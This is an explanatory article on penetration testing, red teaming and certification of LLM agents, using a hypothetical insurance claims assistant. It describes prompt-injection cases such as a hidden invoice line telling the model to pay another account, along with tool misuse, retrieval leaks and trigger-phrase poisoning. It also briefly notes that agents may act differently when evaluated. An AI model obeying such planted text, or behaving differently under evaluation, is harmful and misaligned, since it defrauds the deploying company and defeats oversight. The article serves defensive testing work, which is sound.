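# Penetration testing and security certification of AI systems: what builders do and what client security teams do

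## The parties, the system and the ways of checking its security

Penetration testing and security certification are the two main ways for a company to get outside evidence that a computer system is secure. In a penetration test, hired attackers try to break into a defined system within an agreed time and report the weaknesses they find. In certification, an independent body checks something against a published standard and, if it conforms, issues a statement saying so. Both practices developed around ordinary software and the organisations that run it. Companies now also apply them to applications built on large language models (LLMs), programs that generate text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment, but they suit these applications less well than ordinary software.

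In a hypothetical case, an insurer hires a software firm to build a claims assistant, an agent that handles small claims. A customer emails a photograph of a cracked windscreen and the repairer's invoice. The assistant reads the email, looks up the customer's policy, and pays if the policy covers the damage and the sum is small. The software firm buys access to a commercial model rather than training its own, and that model runs in a cloud company's data centres. The insurer, the software firm, the model provider and the cloud company each have a different view of the system.

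| Party | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Builder (the software firm) | The source code, the standing instructions to the model, its own test results; live claims only if the insurer allows it | The code, the instructions, the set of tools, the fixed limits on each tool |
| Client (the insurer) | Emails, policy records, payments, complaints; often not the source code | Which mailbox and records the assistant can reach, the payment limit, whether it runs at all |
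| Model provider (the company that trained the model) | How it trained the model; the text that reaches its service, within the contract | The model and its built-in safeguards, including when to retire a version |
| Platform provider (the cloud company) | Machines, network traffic, access logs | Hosting software, default settings, physical security |

In practice, one company may be both model provider and platform provider, and where the cloud company runs the model on its own machines, the model provider may never see any of the claims. But in almost any arrangement, no party sees the whole system, and one party can change it just after another has tested it. For example, if the model provider retires the version that the testers attacked, the test report describes a system that no longer runs, even though the builder's code has not changed.

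### What an agent is, and why it is hard to check

An AI agent is an application in which a model chooses and carries out actions through tools, such as sending email or running code. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with cyber security agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, lists the usual parts: the model, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. The claims assistant's tools are a policy lookup and a payment function. Its data sources include every email sent to the claims address, which anyone can write to.

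That open mailbox is the weak point because it exposes the system to prompt injection, which is text planted in a model's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. The attacker needs no password. According to *GreyZone* (2026), a paper on threats to agent applications, the attacker only has to place instructions in a message, document or tool response that they control and the agent will later process. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line of text in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve it for interview. The equivalent for the insurer is a line of white text at the foot of a repair invoice telling the model to approve the claim and pay a different account.

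Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Developers eventually brought SQL injection under control with parameterised queries, which pass input to the database so that the engine can never interpret it as a command. A reviewer can read the code and confirm that the developers used them. David C argues that the comparison is misleading because a language model has no such division between commands and input: inside it "there is only ever 'next token'". The model receives the operator's instructions and the stranger's invoice as one run of text. Prompt injection may therefore never have a complete fix, and the sensible aim is to make attacks less likely and less damaging.

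The research literature broadly agrees. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes the separation of instructions from data as a cornerstone of operating-system security but an open research problem for agents, where most current approaches are "best-effort heuristics". According to *AgentSecBench* (2026), agents often rely on prose inside a prompt where a security proof would use an access rule. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) reviews several defences and finds that they partly reduce risk, based on studies that used different agents, attacks and measures of success. Training a model to give more weight to trusted instructions reduces the problem without removing it. Processing outside text in a separate context is effective, but it limits the agent's ability to combine information across sources, which the claims assistant must do to compare an invoice with a policy.

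A tester cannot settle whether the assistant can resist a doctored invoice by reading code, so the tester has to try invoices, and the possible wordings are endless. Even a hundred failed attacks do not show that the next wording will fail. When an attack succeeds, the cause may remain unclear. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) explains that a model's output cannot show whether the model mistook the outsider's text for its operator's, or identified it correctly and followed it anyway. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that agents may change their behaviour during evaluations, which would make even a clean result weaker evidence of security.

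Reviewers can still check such a system. The same agencies insist that AI systems are fundamentally IT systems, and one of their hypothetical scenarios involves a system similar to the claims assistant. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at launch. An attacker takes over a minor tool connected to the agent, inherits the agent's privileges, and then modifies contracts and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because the trusted agent performed every action. Competent reviewers have known for decades how to find the errors in this scenario, which are too much access, a single permission check and too much trust between components.

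Ordinary code can also enforce limits that the model cannot. If the payment function pays only the bank account on the policy record, and never more than £500, those limits hold whatever text the model produces, and a tester can check them like any other code. David C recommends such safeguards outside the model and passes on a stricter rule that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Taken literally, the rule forbids the claims assistant the insurer first imagined, because the assistant would read emails from strangers, and no insurer lets strangers issue payments. The builder can instead let the model propose a payment and leave the decision to fixed rules or a clerk. The insurer would still have to argue that this design fits the joint agencies' advice to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

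### From scan to accreditation

Clients have several checks to choose from, and the names sound more alike than the checks are.

A vulnerability scan is a mostly automated search for known weaknesses. *Vulnerability Scans & Approved Scanning Vendors* (2024), from the PCI Security Standards Council, gives a standard example: online merchants covered by the council's card-payment rules must show a passing scan of their internet-facing systems at least once every three months, done by a vendor on the council's approved list. A scan passes if it reports no vulnerability ranked medium or high. The council likens a scan to turning a doorknob to see if the door is locked, and a penetration test to picking the lock. A scan of the claims assistant could find an outdated web server, but not the white text on the invoice, because the text does not involve an outdated or wrongly installed component.

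In a penetration test, testers go on to exploit the weaknesses they find. According to definitions in the *penetration testing* entry of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary, assessors working under specific constraints try to defeat a system's security features, and most tests look for combinations of weaknesses that give more access than any single one. A tester might get the claims assistant to reveal another customer's policy number, then use the number to get a false claim approved. *Vulnerability and penetration testing*, the UK government's guidance for its own digital services, tells teams to run both scans and penetration tests frequently as they build, on the whole system and not only the software.

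Red teaming is the loosest of these terms. In security it has meant an attack organised around a goal, as a real adversary would organise one. In the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, for example, testers use intelligence about attackers to mimic an attempt on a financial firm's important business services, including the people and processes behind them. In AI the term often means something else. NIST's *artificial intelligence red-teaming* entry covers any structured effort to find flaws in an AI system, and *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that some experts consider attacking a model with prompts closer to stress testing. An insurer that orders "a red team" should therefore ask whether it will get a batch of hostile prompts or an attempt to steal money from the claims department by any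 route that works.

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for this field, defines an audit as obtaining relevant information about something and evaluating it objectively to see how far it fulfils specified requirements. An auditor might start with the builder's rule that two people review every code change, then check a sample of changes for the second reviewer's name. The changes could pass this audit even if both reviewers missed a vulnerability in the code.

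An attestation is a signed statement that follows such work. In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, the word covers any statement that something has met its requirements, whoever issues it. Clients usually meet the narrower sense that accountants use, which is an auditor's opinion on an organisation's own claims about its controls. SOC 2 is the common example. According to the *Comparison of SOC 1®, SOC 2®, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), a SOC 2 report contains a description of the system, a written assertion by management and the auditor's opinion.

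Certification is a third party's statement that something meets a named standard. The usual security example is a certificate against ISO/IEC 27001, which covers an organisation's management system, meaning the policies, roles and reviews it uses to govern information security. ISO/IEC 42001 is the counterpart for AI, and AIUC-1 is a newer standard for AI agents.

Accreditation is formal recognition that a certifying or auditing body is competent and impartial. For example, the UK's national accreditation body, UKAS, accredits firms to issue ISO/IEC 27001 certificates. According to *What is certification?* (2021) by IAF, the former international association of accreditation bodies, accreditation is voluntary in most countries. A certificate can therefore come from a body whose competence nobody has confirmed, so a careful client looks up the issuer. NCSC runs a similar scheme for penetration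 testers, described in *CHECK penetration testing*, which assures companies that test the UK public sector and critical infrastructure. This assurance does not cover the systems they test.

In older US government definitions that NIST still lists, accreditation is a senior official's decision to let a system operate and to explicitly accept the risk. A federal client who hears that a system is "accredited" may well think that someone in authority has taken responsibility for it, which a certification body's accreditation never implies.

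### Building to a standard

A builder can follow a standard without paying anyone to certify the result. A plausible choice for the claims assistant is the European standard ETSI EN 304 223, which sets baseline security requirements for AI systems and which the NCSC recommends in a 2026 post that New Business republished. The builder records how the design meets each requirement and keeps the analysis of likely attacks, the permissions of each tool, the test results and the logs as evidence. The builder can then attest that it conforms by signing a statement, which ISO/IEC calls a declaration. Certification against the same requirements would add a judgement by a body that is independent of the builder and has no interest in using the product.

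The insurer also has an option between these two, which tends to be overlooked. It can inspect the builder's evidence itself or send someone to do so. ISO/IEC calls this a second-party activity and has no special term for the approval that a customer gives at the end of it. If an outside consultant works on the builder's behalf and under its control, the check still counts as the builder's own. That matters for penetration tests, which builders often commission themselves and then show to clients. The insurer can't tell from a famous testing firm's name on the cover whether the builder chose the scope, or which version of the report it is reading.

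### Who answers for what

In practice, people mix up five responsibilities: building the controls, testing them, repairing them, vouching for them, and accepting the remaining risk. Testers might, for instance, get the claims assistant to pay a doctored invoice.

Several parties set up the controls that failed. The model provider trained the model to resist planted instructions, the builder wrote the payment code, and the insurer set the limit and opened the mailbox to the public. Suppliers often publish a division of such duties, known as shared responsibility, but it still has to match the actual system.

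Different parties may be responsible for testing a system and repairing it. The PCI Security Standards Council explains this even for simple websites. A merchant whose site runs on another company's servers must ask whether the host's scans cover the site, arrange a scan if they do not, and work with the host on a repair if the host's scan fails. In the insurer's case the testers found the weakness, but testers usually have no authority to change anything. The insurer can lower the limit the same day, and the builder can make the payment function refuse unknown accounts. The model provider could try to train the behaviour away, but on its own timetable and for all its customers at once.

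Vouching is also a separate act. A tester who repeats the attack after the repair and sees it fail can vouch for little more than that repair on that version. An auditor or certification body can vouch for what its statement covers, but ISO/IEC says this assurance "does not, of itself, provide contractual or other legal guarantees".

Some risk will remain, because no repair can cover every possible wording of an invoice. David C writes that those who own the risk need to know this, and that a language model may be a poor choice for a system that cannot tolerate it. In the post that New Business republished, the NCSC holds people responsible for the decision to deploy, the access granted, the safeguards and the consequences. It advises organisations, before they connect an agent to real data, to settle who owns it, who approves its access and who can stop it. A test report or certificate can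 inform the decision to deploy, but someone at the insurer has to make it.

### What the evidence can show

Several kinds of evidence bear on how well these arrangements work. Published standards and contracts show what the parties committed to do, but not whether they did it. Economic and legal arguments can explain why a builder or client would pay for one form of proof over another, but they do not measure how well it protects anybody. A report of a real test proves that particular weaknesses existed on particular dates. It cannot show how many the testers missed, since nobody knows the total. Controlled experiments avoid this problem by using systems whose flaws the researchers already know, though the setting is artificial. The record of certificates and later breaches comes closest to showing what the insurer wants to know, which is whether certified suppliers suffer fewer incidents.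 It is also the hardest to interpret, because the firms that seek certificates may have been more careful to begin with.

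## What a penetration test of an AI application examines

Testers of an AI application follow much the same stages as testers of other software. They get written permission, agree on a scope, work out who might attack and how, obtain accounts, attack, report what they found, and retest after the repairs. *AI security testing*, a free guide from the OWASP AI Exchange, sets out eight such steps. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation whose lists of common weaknesses testers often use as a starting point. The attack and the retest change most when the application uses a language model, because the same input can fail on one try and succeed on the next.

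### Permission, scope and threat model

Breaking into a computer system without permission is a crime in many countries, so the owner authorises the test in writing before it starts. *Agentic Security* (Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues, 2026), a paper on penetration testing with AI agents, makes every technique it describes conditional on written authorisation that names the target. Testing the claims assistant requires authorisation from more than one company. The insurer can authorise attacks on its mailbox and policy records, and the builder can authorise attacks on its code and test servers. Neither can authorise attacks on the cloud company's machines or the model provider's service, because those companies set their own terms for testing.

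The parties then agree on the scope. According to *How We Test AI* (Damiris, 2026), the testing firm Anvil Secure tests the customer's configuration of the model and the custom software around it, but not the cloud infrastructure that the provider manages. Within that scope, it tests the whole chain from inputs to effects on other systems, not just the model.

Before attacking anything, the firm builds a threat model, a structured account of what could go wrong and who could cause it. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) places threat modelling in the design and development phases, so a builder who follows it will already have a threat model to give the testers. Applied to the claims assistant, Anvil Secure's steps would run roughly as follows. The testers write down what the assistant is for and how much it does unsupervised, including that it settles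 small claims without a clerk seeing them. They record the model's provider, family and version, because its safeguards and update schedule affect the results. They map the components, including any tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to other software. They mark the trust boundaries, such as the points where a stranger's email enters and where the model's proposal reaches the payment code. They list what an attacker would want, such as customers' addresses and the payment service's keys. Then they work out what the agent can read, write and trigger, and which attacks follow from that.

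The result is an inventory of test cases, and the testers are unlikely to find much outside it. CSET's *AI Red-Teaming Design* compares choosing what to test to a bank deciding whether to test its locks or its staff. Lockpicks help testers open locks but make them look suspicious to the employees they are trying to fool. If the tools do not match the bank's priorities, the test may give it a false sense of security. An insurer whose threat model contains only anonymous outsiders would learn little about a dishonest repairer who submits one altered invoice among forty genuine ones each month.

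Buyers also have to judge the testers. OWASP publishes criteria for this, and its summary contrasts meaningful testing with what it calls "jailbreak-only" offerings, in which the vendor only tries prompts that get a model to drop its built-in restrictions. According to Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder*, the warning signs in the criteria include passing off stock prompt libraries as original work, promising complete coverage, and examining only the model's output.

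### What the testers get to see and touch

Testers who start with no inside knowledge spend much of their time discovering things a developer could tell them in an hour. Builders therefore often give them documentation, ordinary user accounts and sometimes the source code. For the claims assistant, testers would need accounts for at least two invented policyholders, so they can try to reach one customer's records from the other's account.

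The testers also need a system that behaves like the real one. OWASP AI Exchange recommends the same model version, prompts, tools, permissions and configuration as in production. The testers should send attacks through the system's normal entry point, where its filters operate, and not straight to the model. To test planted documents, the builder may have to set up a special entry point so that a test invoice follows the same route as a customer's.

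Realistic testing is difficult when the system moves money. The criteria reported by Help Net Security call for safe sandboxing, meaning an isolated copy where a destructive action does no harm, and for logs detailed enough to replay a multi-step attack. But any difference between the copy and the original can make the test results wrong. If the copy's payment service is broken, every attempted fraud will fail and the assistant will look secure. OWASP AI Exchange advises testers to confirm first that the controls work under normal conditions. The insurer should also ask how long the testers keep its data and whether outside model providers receive any of it.

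### The ordinary part of the test

Patel (2026), in *LLM API Pentesting*, describes the work as combining two disciplines. The first is ordinary security testing of an API, an interface through which programs call one another. It covers login, traffic encryption, request limits, and connections to other systems. An ordinary API normally responds to the same request in the same way, so one or two attempts usually show whether a weakness exists.

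In this part of the test, testers run familiar checks on the claims assistant. They check whether a customer can open someone else's photographs by changing a number in the web address, and whether anyone on the internet can read the cloud storage that holds the invoices. They also check whether a developer left the payment service's key in the source code, and whether the program that opens PDF attachments runs code hidden in a malformed file. The OWASP AI Exchange treats document readers, search indexes and tool servers as ordinary targets for long-known attacks, and recommends that testers combine this work with the attacks on the model.

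Automated scans usually come first; Cobalt, a testing firm, says they set the stage for the penetration test. Noumi and colleagues divide the whole job into four kinds of work and describe what is missed when each is skipped. Static analysis reads source code without running it, and testers who skip it miss passwords left in the code's version history. Dynamic analysis exercises the running application, and without it nobody confirms that an attacker can reach a flaw. Penetration testing in the narrow sense chains small weaknesses into a demonstrated attack, and without it developers receive a long list of severity scores with no account of the harm. AI red teaming attacks the model inside the product, through a channel that a conventional web firewall does not inspect.

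Weaknesses in the claims assistant that look harmless on their own can be serious in combination. If claim numbers run in sequence, most reviewers would rate that a minor fault. But if the assistant also emails the status of any claim, as a convenience, to whoever quotes its number, a stranger could go through the insurer's whole list of claimants by trying one number after another.

### What AI adds

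OWASP maintains two lists of the main risks of AI, one for LLM applications and one for agents. OWASP (2026) announced the latest edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications, and SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists the risks in order. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) introduced the list for agents in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*.

| No. | LLM applications (2026) | Agents (2025) |
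|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Hijacking of the agent's goal |
| 2 | Disclosure of sensitive information | Misuse of tools |
| 3 | Excessive agency (more power than the task needs) | Abuse of identity and privileges |
| 4 | Supply chain | Supply chain |
| 5 | Poisoning of data or models | Unexpected code execution |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption (runaway use of computing or money) | Poisoning of memory and context |
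| 7 | Misinformation | Insecure communication between agents |
| 8 | Exposure of hidden context, such as standing instructions | Cascading failures |
| 9 | Weaknesses in search indexes ("vectors and embeddings") | Exploitation of people's trust in agents |
| 10 | Improper handling of output | Rogue agents |

These rankings rest partly on opinion. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that OWASP checked its community vote against actual incidents for the first time, using 7,714 of them, and that the two did not always agree. Prompt injection ranked first for the third time, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* notes that relatively few cases have been recorded. This could mean that attacks are rare or that victims seldom recognise them. Michael Bargury of Zenity, a company that backs the project, says in OWASP's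 announcement that the vote and the incident record agree most clearly on excessive agency. The agent list has less evidence behind it. Sotiropoulos and colleagues say that its risks are not theoretical, but their launch post names a specific incident for only six of the ten.

A tester can still use the lists as a reminder of what to try. For the claims assistant, six kinds of test matter most.

**Prompt injection.** The attack is direct when the user types the hostile instruction, and indirect when the instruction arrives in other content, like the doctored invoice. OWASP AI Exchange describes a procedure for testing both. The testers collect known attacks, discard those whose success the client would accept, and adapt the rest to the system. Rude language from the claims assistant would embarrass the insurer, but a promise to pay might bind it, so the testers concentrate on promises and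 payments. They pair each attack with a way to detect success, and they vary wording, encoding and format to see whether filters catch only the familiar versions. The best way to detect an action is to check its effect downstream, for example by looking in the payment log to see whether the money moved, whatever the assistant wrote in its reply. Testers also run long exchanges separately, since a model that refuses at the first message may comply by the tenth.

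**Leaks from retrieved documents.** Many applications search a collection of documents and add the most relevant passages to the model's input. This is called retrieval-augmented generation. If the assistant searches past claims, a question about one windscreen may bring back another customer's file. OWASP AI Exchange advises testers to bypass the model and query the search index directly under different users' accounts. If the index returns a file the user has no right to see, the application has failed the test, even if the model does not quote the file. Testers also delete a document at its source and check that it disappears from the index and any stored copies. To test for planted instructions, they submit a document by the route an attacker would use, then confirm that the search finds it, because a harmless result might otherwise show only that the document never reached the model.

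**Misuse of tools.** The testers call the payment function directly and request too much money, payment to the wrong account, or a second payment on the same claim. OWASP AI Exchange recommends testing these limits separately from the model, since they have to hold even when an injection succeeds. Testers should also check combinations of tools. If the payment function pays only the account on the policy record, but the assistant can also update bank details, an attacker could change the account first and then make a claim.

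**Unsafe handling of output.** Another program often processes what the model writes. For example, a clerk's browser may display the assistant's summary of a claim. If the page treats the summary as web code, an attacker who influences the summary can influence the page. This is an established weakness that attackers can now exploit through the model, and the standard fix is for the page to treat the model's text as untrusted. Testers check links, formatting and code everywhere the text ends up.

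**Access between customers.** Testers check whether one policyholder can reach another's data and, if the builder sells the same assistant to several insurers, whether one insurer can reach another's. OWASP AI Exchange suggests trying this from a low-privilege account, with both direct questions and planted documents. If customers share memory or an index, a leak may not be noticed until one of them asks a question that brings up another's data.

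The assistant depends on software libraries, connectors and a model that other companies maintain. Testers check where each comes from and what would happen if someone replaced it with a tampered version. The OWASP AI Exchange mentions substituted models and altered tools that get around the output filters.

The broader guides cover much more than security. OWASP's AI Testing Guide has 32 tests: 14 for the application, seven for the model, six for the infrastructure and five for the data. Some check for biased content, explainability and the diversity of training data. An insurer may well want those, but a client who orders "a test against the OWASP guide" should specify which tests it means. Otherwise, it may pay for a fairness review when it wanted someone to attack the payments.

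### How many tries are enough

A model can respond differently to the same input, so testers have to repeat their attacks. OWASP AI Exchange recommends that they report how often each attack succeeded instead of a single pass or fail.

Suppose each try succeeds with probability *p*, and the tries are independent, so that the result of one says nothing about the next. One try fails with probability 1 − *p*. All *n* tries fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that the testers see at least one success is therefore

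1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Success rate per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 300 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 26% | 63% |

If a doctored invoice has a 1% chance of working on each try, 100 tries will reveal the flaw about 63% of the time, and 1,000 tries almost always will.

The same formula gives a limit on what a clean result can prove. If 300 tries all fail, setting (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ equal to 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one in twenty such 300-try tests would come out clean. This limit is called a 95% confidence bound, and it is roughly 3 divided by the number of tries. Lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean tries.

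Even 1% matters when anyone can write to the mailbox. If the true rate is just under the bound, a fraudster who sends 300 invoices has roughly a 95% chance that the assistant approves at least one. The £500 limit caps the loss on each claim, but the test doesn't measure how many invoices will arrive.

The tries in a real test are rarely independent. If testers send 30 different wordings ten times each, and every wording either always works or never does, the 300 tries give no more information than 30. If all of them fail, the upper bound on the success rate is about 10% at 95% confidence, and it applies only to the kind of wordings these testers thought of. A large total in a report can therefore be misleading unless the report also gives the number of distinct attacks.

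A real attacker departs from the formula in the other direction, by learning from each failure. If the assistant explains that it rejected an invoice because the date was missing, the next invoice will have a date. In an invented example where the chance of success starts at 0.1% and doubles with each try, the attacker has about a 72% chance of succeeding within ten tries, compared with 1% if the chance stays at 0.1%. Testers cannot put an upper limit on the success rate of an attacker who changes method by repeating fixed attempts, however many they make. Good testers therefore adapt too, and OWASP AI Exchange tells them to assume that attackers already know the published attacks. It also warns against dismissing rare, high-impact outcomes because they seldom appeared in the test.

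An automated scorer sometimes cannot determine whether an attack worked, for instance because the response was garbled or evasive. Noumi and colleagues show that recording such cases as failed attacks biases every figure calculated from them, and that the errors are concentrated in the most evasive and severe responses. If a scorer cannot judge ten of 300 attempts and the other 290 failed, the observed success rate could be anywhere from zero to 3.3%, so a person should read those ten responses.

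### Report, repair and retest

A useful finding includes steps to reproduce the attack, how often it worked and what harm it caused. For agents, OWASP AI Exchange proposes ranking findings by how far the agent can act alone, whether the effect persists across sessions, whether it spreads to other agents, and whether anyone can undo it. By that measure, an unauthorised payment ranks above an offensive reply. Under the criteria that Help Net Security describes, a person should also verify the severe findings. The report should list what the testers did not examine, such as a route for incoming documents, because OWASP AI Exchange counts gaps in coverage as findings.

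The kind of repair determines how hard it is to check. If the builder changes the payment function to refuse unknown accounts, a tester can read the change, make a few direct calls and be reasonably sure it works. If the builder only rewrites the model's instructions, the tester has to repeat the attack many times, because a few failures are weak evidence. For an attack that worked once in 20 tries, a tester who repeats it ten times after the repair would see ten failures about 60% of the time even if the builder had changed nothing. It takes 59 failures in a row to bring that chance below 5%. The tester should also try new variations, since a repair may block only the wording in the report.

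Builders must also check whether the protections block genuine requests. A filter that rejects every invoice with unusual formatting would stop some attacks, but it would also reject invoices from honest customers. OWASP AI Exchange calls for tests with harmless inputs so that the client can see how often this happens.

### What the scope usually leaves out

Most test scopes exclude the cloud provider's infrastructure, as Anvil Secure's does, so the insurer has to rely on other evidence about the provider's buildings, machines and staff. The insurer's own settings on that cloud remain in scope, because the customer is responsible for mistakes such as a badly configured storage folder.

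Testers of a bought-in model normally leave out its training as well, because neither the builder nor the client can inspect it. They can observe only how the finished model behaves, and the sampling formula shows how little that may reveal. If someone tampered with the training data so that one rare phrase switches off the model's caution, testers would have almost no chance of finding the phrase, while the attacker who planted it might succeed every time. OWASP's testing guide includes tests for poisoned training sets and models, but they mainly suit companies that train or adapt their own models.

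A penetration test covers only the version tested. Small changes to prompts, model settings, tool permissions or approval steps can bring old failures back unnoticed, so OWASP's *Agent Security Regression Harness*, an early-stage project, lets builders turn known attacks into automated tests that run after each change. These tests are useful, but they catch only attacks that somebody has already recorded. OWASP AI Exchange recommends rerunning the full penetration test regularly, at least before deployment, and revising the attacks as methods improve.

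Many scopes leave out social engineering, which means tricking people rather than machines. This may matter little in an ordinary web test, but an agent often has a person as its last safeguard. Sotiropoulos and colleagues warn that confident, polished explanations have led people to approve harmful actions. OWASP AI Exchange suggests testing whether false urgency, confusing requests or tiredness can get a bad request past a reviewer who would normally stop it. If the insurer relies on clerks to catch what the model misses, it should include them in the test and warn their managers beforehand.

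### A scope for the claims assistant

Suppose the builder has chosen the safer design, in which the model only proposes payments. Fixed rules decide payments of up to £500, and a clerk decides larger ones. Before handover, the builder tests a copy of the system with invented customers. The insurer's security team, or testers it hires, then checks the installed system with its real permissions.

| Item | Builder, before handover | Insurer or its hired testers, afterwards |
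|---|---|---|
| Version | Records the code release, standing instructions, model version and settings | Confirms that the installed system matches the record |
| Email and attachments | Sends doctored emails, PDFs and photographs; reports distinct attacks, tries and success rates | Writes its own attacks and sends them through the insurer's mail filters |
| Policy lookup | Requests one invented customer's record from another's session | Repeats this under the insurer's real access rules |
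| Past claims and handbook | Plants a document by the normal upload route; queries the index without the model | Checks that staff permissions and deletions carry over to the index |
| Payment function | Calls it directly with excessive sums, wrong accounts and duplicate claims | Tries the same against the live limits, with token sums and a test account |
| Model's text on screen | Checks that the clerk's page treats links and code as plain text | Checks other places where the text ends up, such as spreadsheets and reports |
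| Website, network and cloud | Scans and tests its own code and default settings | Tests the insurer's accounts, network rules and storage settings |
| Third-party components | Lists each component, its source and its version | Compares the list with what is running |
| Logs and shutdown | Checks that the assistant cannot alter its own logs | Times how long staff take to notice an attack and stop the assistant |
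| Clerks | Supplies realistic doctored claims | Places them in the normal queue, with managers' agreement |
| Honest claims | Counts how many genuine-looking claims the assistant wrongly refuses | Repeats the count on a sample of past claims |

The builder and the insurer test different things, even where rows in the table look like duplicates. The builder can read the code and repair it cheaply before handover, but it cannot know that the insurer will later connect the assistant to a mailbox with ten years of correspondence, or give it an account that can edit policies as well as read them. If money is short, the insurer should first test the payment function and the policy lookup, where a few direct tests give firm answers, and then test with invoices it has doctored itself.

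The written scope would exclude the cloud company's infrastructure, the model's training and any attack on real customers. It would also give the test dates, the people to call if something breaks, and the events that require a new test. For the claims assistant, those events are a new model version, a new tool or data source, a change to the standing instructions, and any rise in the £500 limit.

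## What certificates and audit reports cover

A penetration test covers one version of one system, whereas most security certificates cover the company behind it. An auditor who certifies the builder of the claims assistant checks how the firm approves code changes, closes the accounts of departing staff, handles incidents and reviews its risks. The auditor can finish without testing the assistant itself. Fieldguide makes the same point to accounting firms in *What AIUC-1 certification means for AI in audit*, writing that the usual reports on a supplier cover the company but not how a particular agent handles malicious prompts or malformed documents. Fieldguide sells a certified agent, so it has an interest in stressing this gap, but the older schemes' rules support its claim.

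A few newer schemes do assess a deployed system or a single agent, but fewer people have examined how well they work.

### SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001

The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the US professional body for accountants, sets the criteria for SOC 2, and licensed accounting firms carry out the examinations. The criteria cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the builder decides which of the others to add. The builder also writes the description of the system that the auditor examines, so a report may cover its older products and leave out the claims assistant.

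A Type I report gives the auditor's opinion on whether the firm had suitable controls in place on a particular date. A Type II report also covers whether those controls worked over a period, commonly three to twelve months. If a builder requires a second person to review every change, a Type I auditor might read the rule and look at one approved change, while a Type II auditor would look for approvals in a sample of the period's changes.

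The sample can miss violations. If the firm made 200 changes and ten skipped approval, an auditor who checks 25 at random has about a one in four chance of picking none of the ten.

A SOC 2 report gives an auditor's opinion, which is sometimes qualified, rather than a pass or fail. A Type II report also describes each test and any exceptions. An insurer that reads only the cover page can miss an exception on a control it relies on. The report also lists the client's duties, and it may exclude, or "carve out", the builder's suppliers. If the cloud company and the model provider are carved out, the opinion covers neither. A SOC 2 report has no expiry date because it describes a past date or period, but clients commonly want one from the last twelve months.

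According to Umesh, a draft the AICPA published in October 2026 would add AI-related "points of focus" to the criteria, covering prompt manipulation, data poisoning, model monitoring, training data and automated decisions. The AICPA is taking comments until 15 January 2027. If it approves the draft, the new criteria will apply to examinations that start on or after 31 December 2027, and firms may adopt them earlier.

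The change may matter less than it seems. Under the current criteria, points of focus are examples of what a company might consider in meeting a criterion, and the auditor does not have to check each one. Unless the AICPA alters that rule, an auditor could complete an examination under the new criteria by reading the builder's policy on prompt manipulation, even if nobody had tested the system for it. If the builder's audit period is the calendar year 2028, the insurer will also have to wait until 2029 to see the report.

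An ISO/IEC 27001 audit leads to a certificate instead of an opinion. A certification body audits the firm's information security management system, issues a certificate that normally lasts three years, and returns each year for a smaller surveillance audit. The standard requires the firm to assess its risks and choose how to treat them. Its 2022 edition lists 93 controls, and the firm may leave out those it considers irrelevant if it gives reasons. It records these choices in a statement of applicability. The insurer should request that document along with the certificate, because a certificate's scope is often only a sentence or two. A certificate for "software development at the Leeds office", for example, would not cover an assistant that the builder's team in Lisbon wrote.

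Neither scheme explicitly requires a penetration test, but many firms commission one and give the report to the auditor. The auditor checks that the test took place and that the firm dealt with the findings, but does not repeat the attacks.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows about prompt injection

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, applies the same approach to AI. The certification body judges the firm's AI management system, on the same three-year cycle. The standard targets that system rather than the behaviour of agents, as Lenny Zeltser, a security executive who teaches at the SANS Institute, writes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. Clients easily misread the certificate's name as meaning that somebody has checked the AI.

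To certify the builder, an auditor would look for a policy on AI, named people responsible for it, and an assessment of each AI system's risks, including its effects on people such as claimants. The auditor would then look for plans to treat those risks, records of testing before release, monitoring afterwards, and a procedure for correcting failures. A builder that assesses its risks honestly will almost certainly list prompt injection. But the standard does not prescribe a set of attacks or a maximum success rate, and the builder sets its own criteria for the risk it will accept.

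Two builders could therefore hold the same certificate with very different products. One sends 3,000 varied doctored invoices to its assistant before each release and holds the release back if any payment goes through. The other sends 20 stock prompts once a year, records the risk as moderate, and has a director sign off on it. If every attack fails and the attempts are independent, the first builder has shown with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 0.1%, while the second has shown only that it is below about 14%. A good auditor might well question the second builder's judgement, but the standard sets no threshold that would settle the question.

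The certificate has some value even when an attack succeeds. A certified firm should have someone responsible for the problem, logs to consult and a procedure for finding the cause. If the builder promised to test every release but has no records for March, a surveillance audit has a fair chance of exposing the gap. For these reasons, an insurer choosing between two otherwise similar builders could reasonably prefer the certified one, but it could not infer that the certified builder's assistant is harder to fool.

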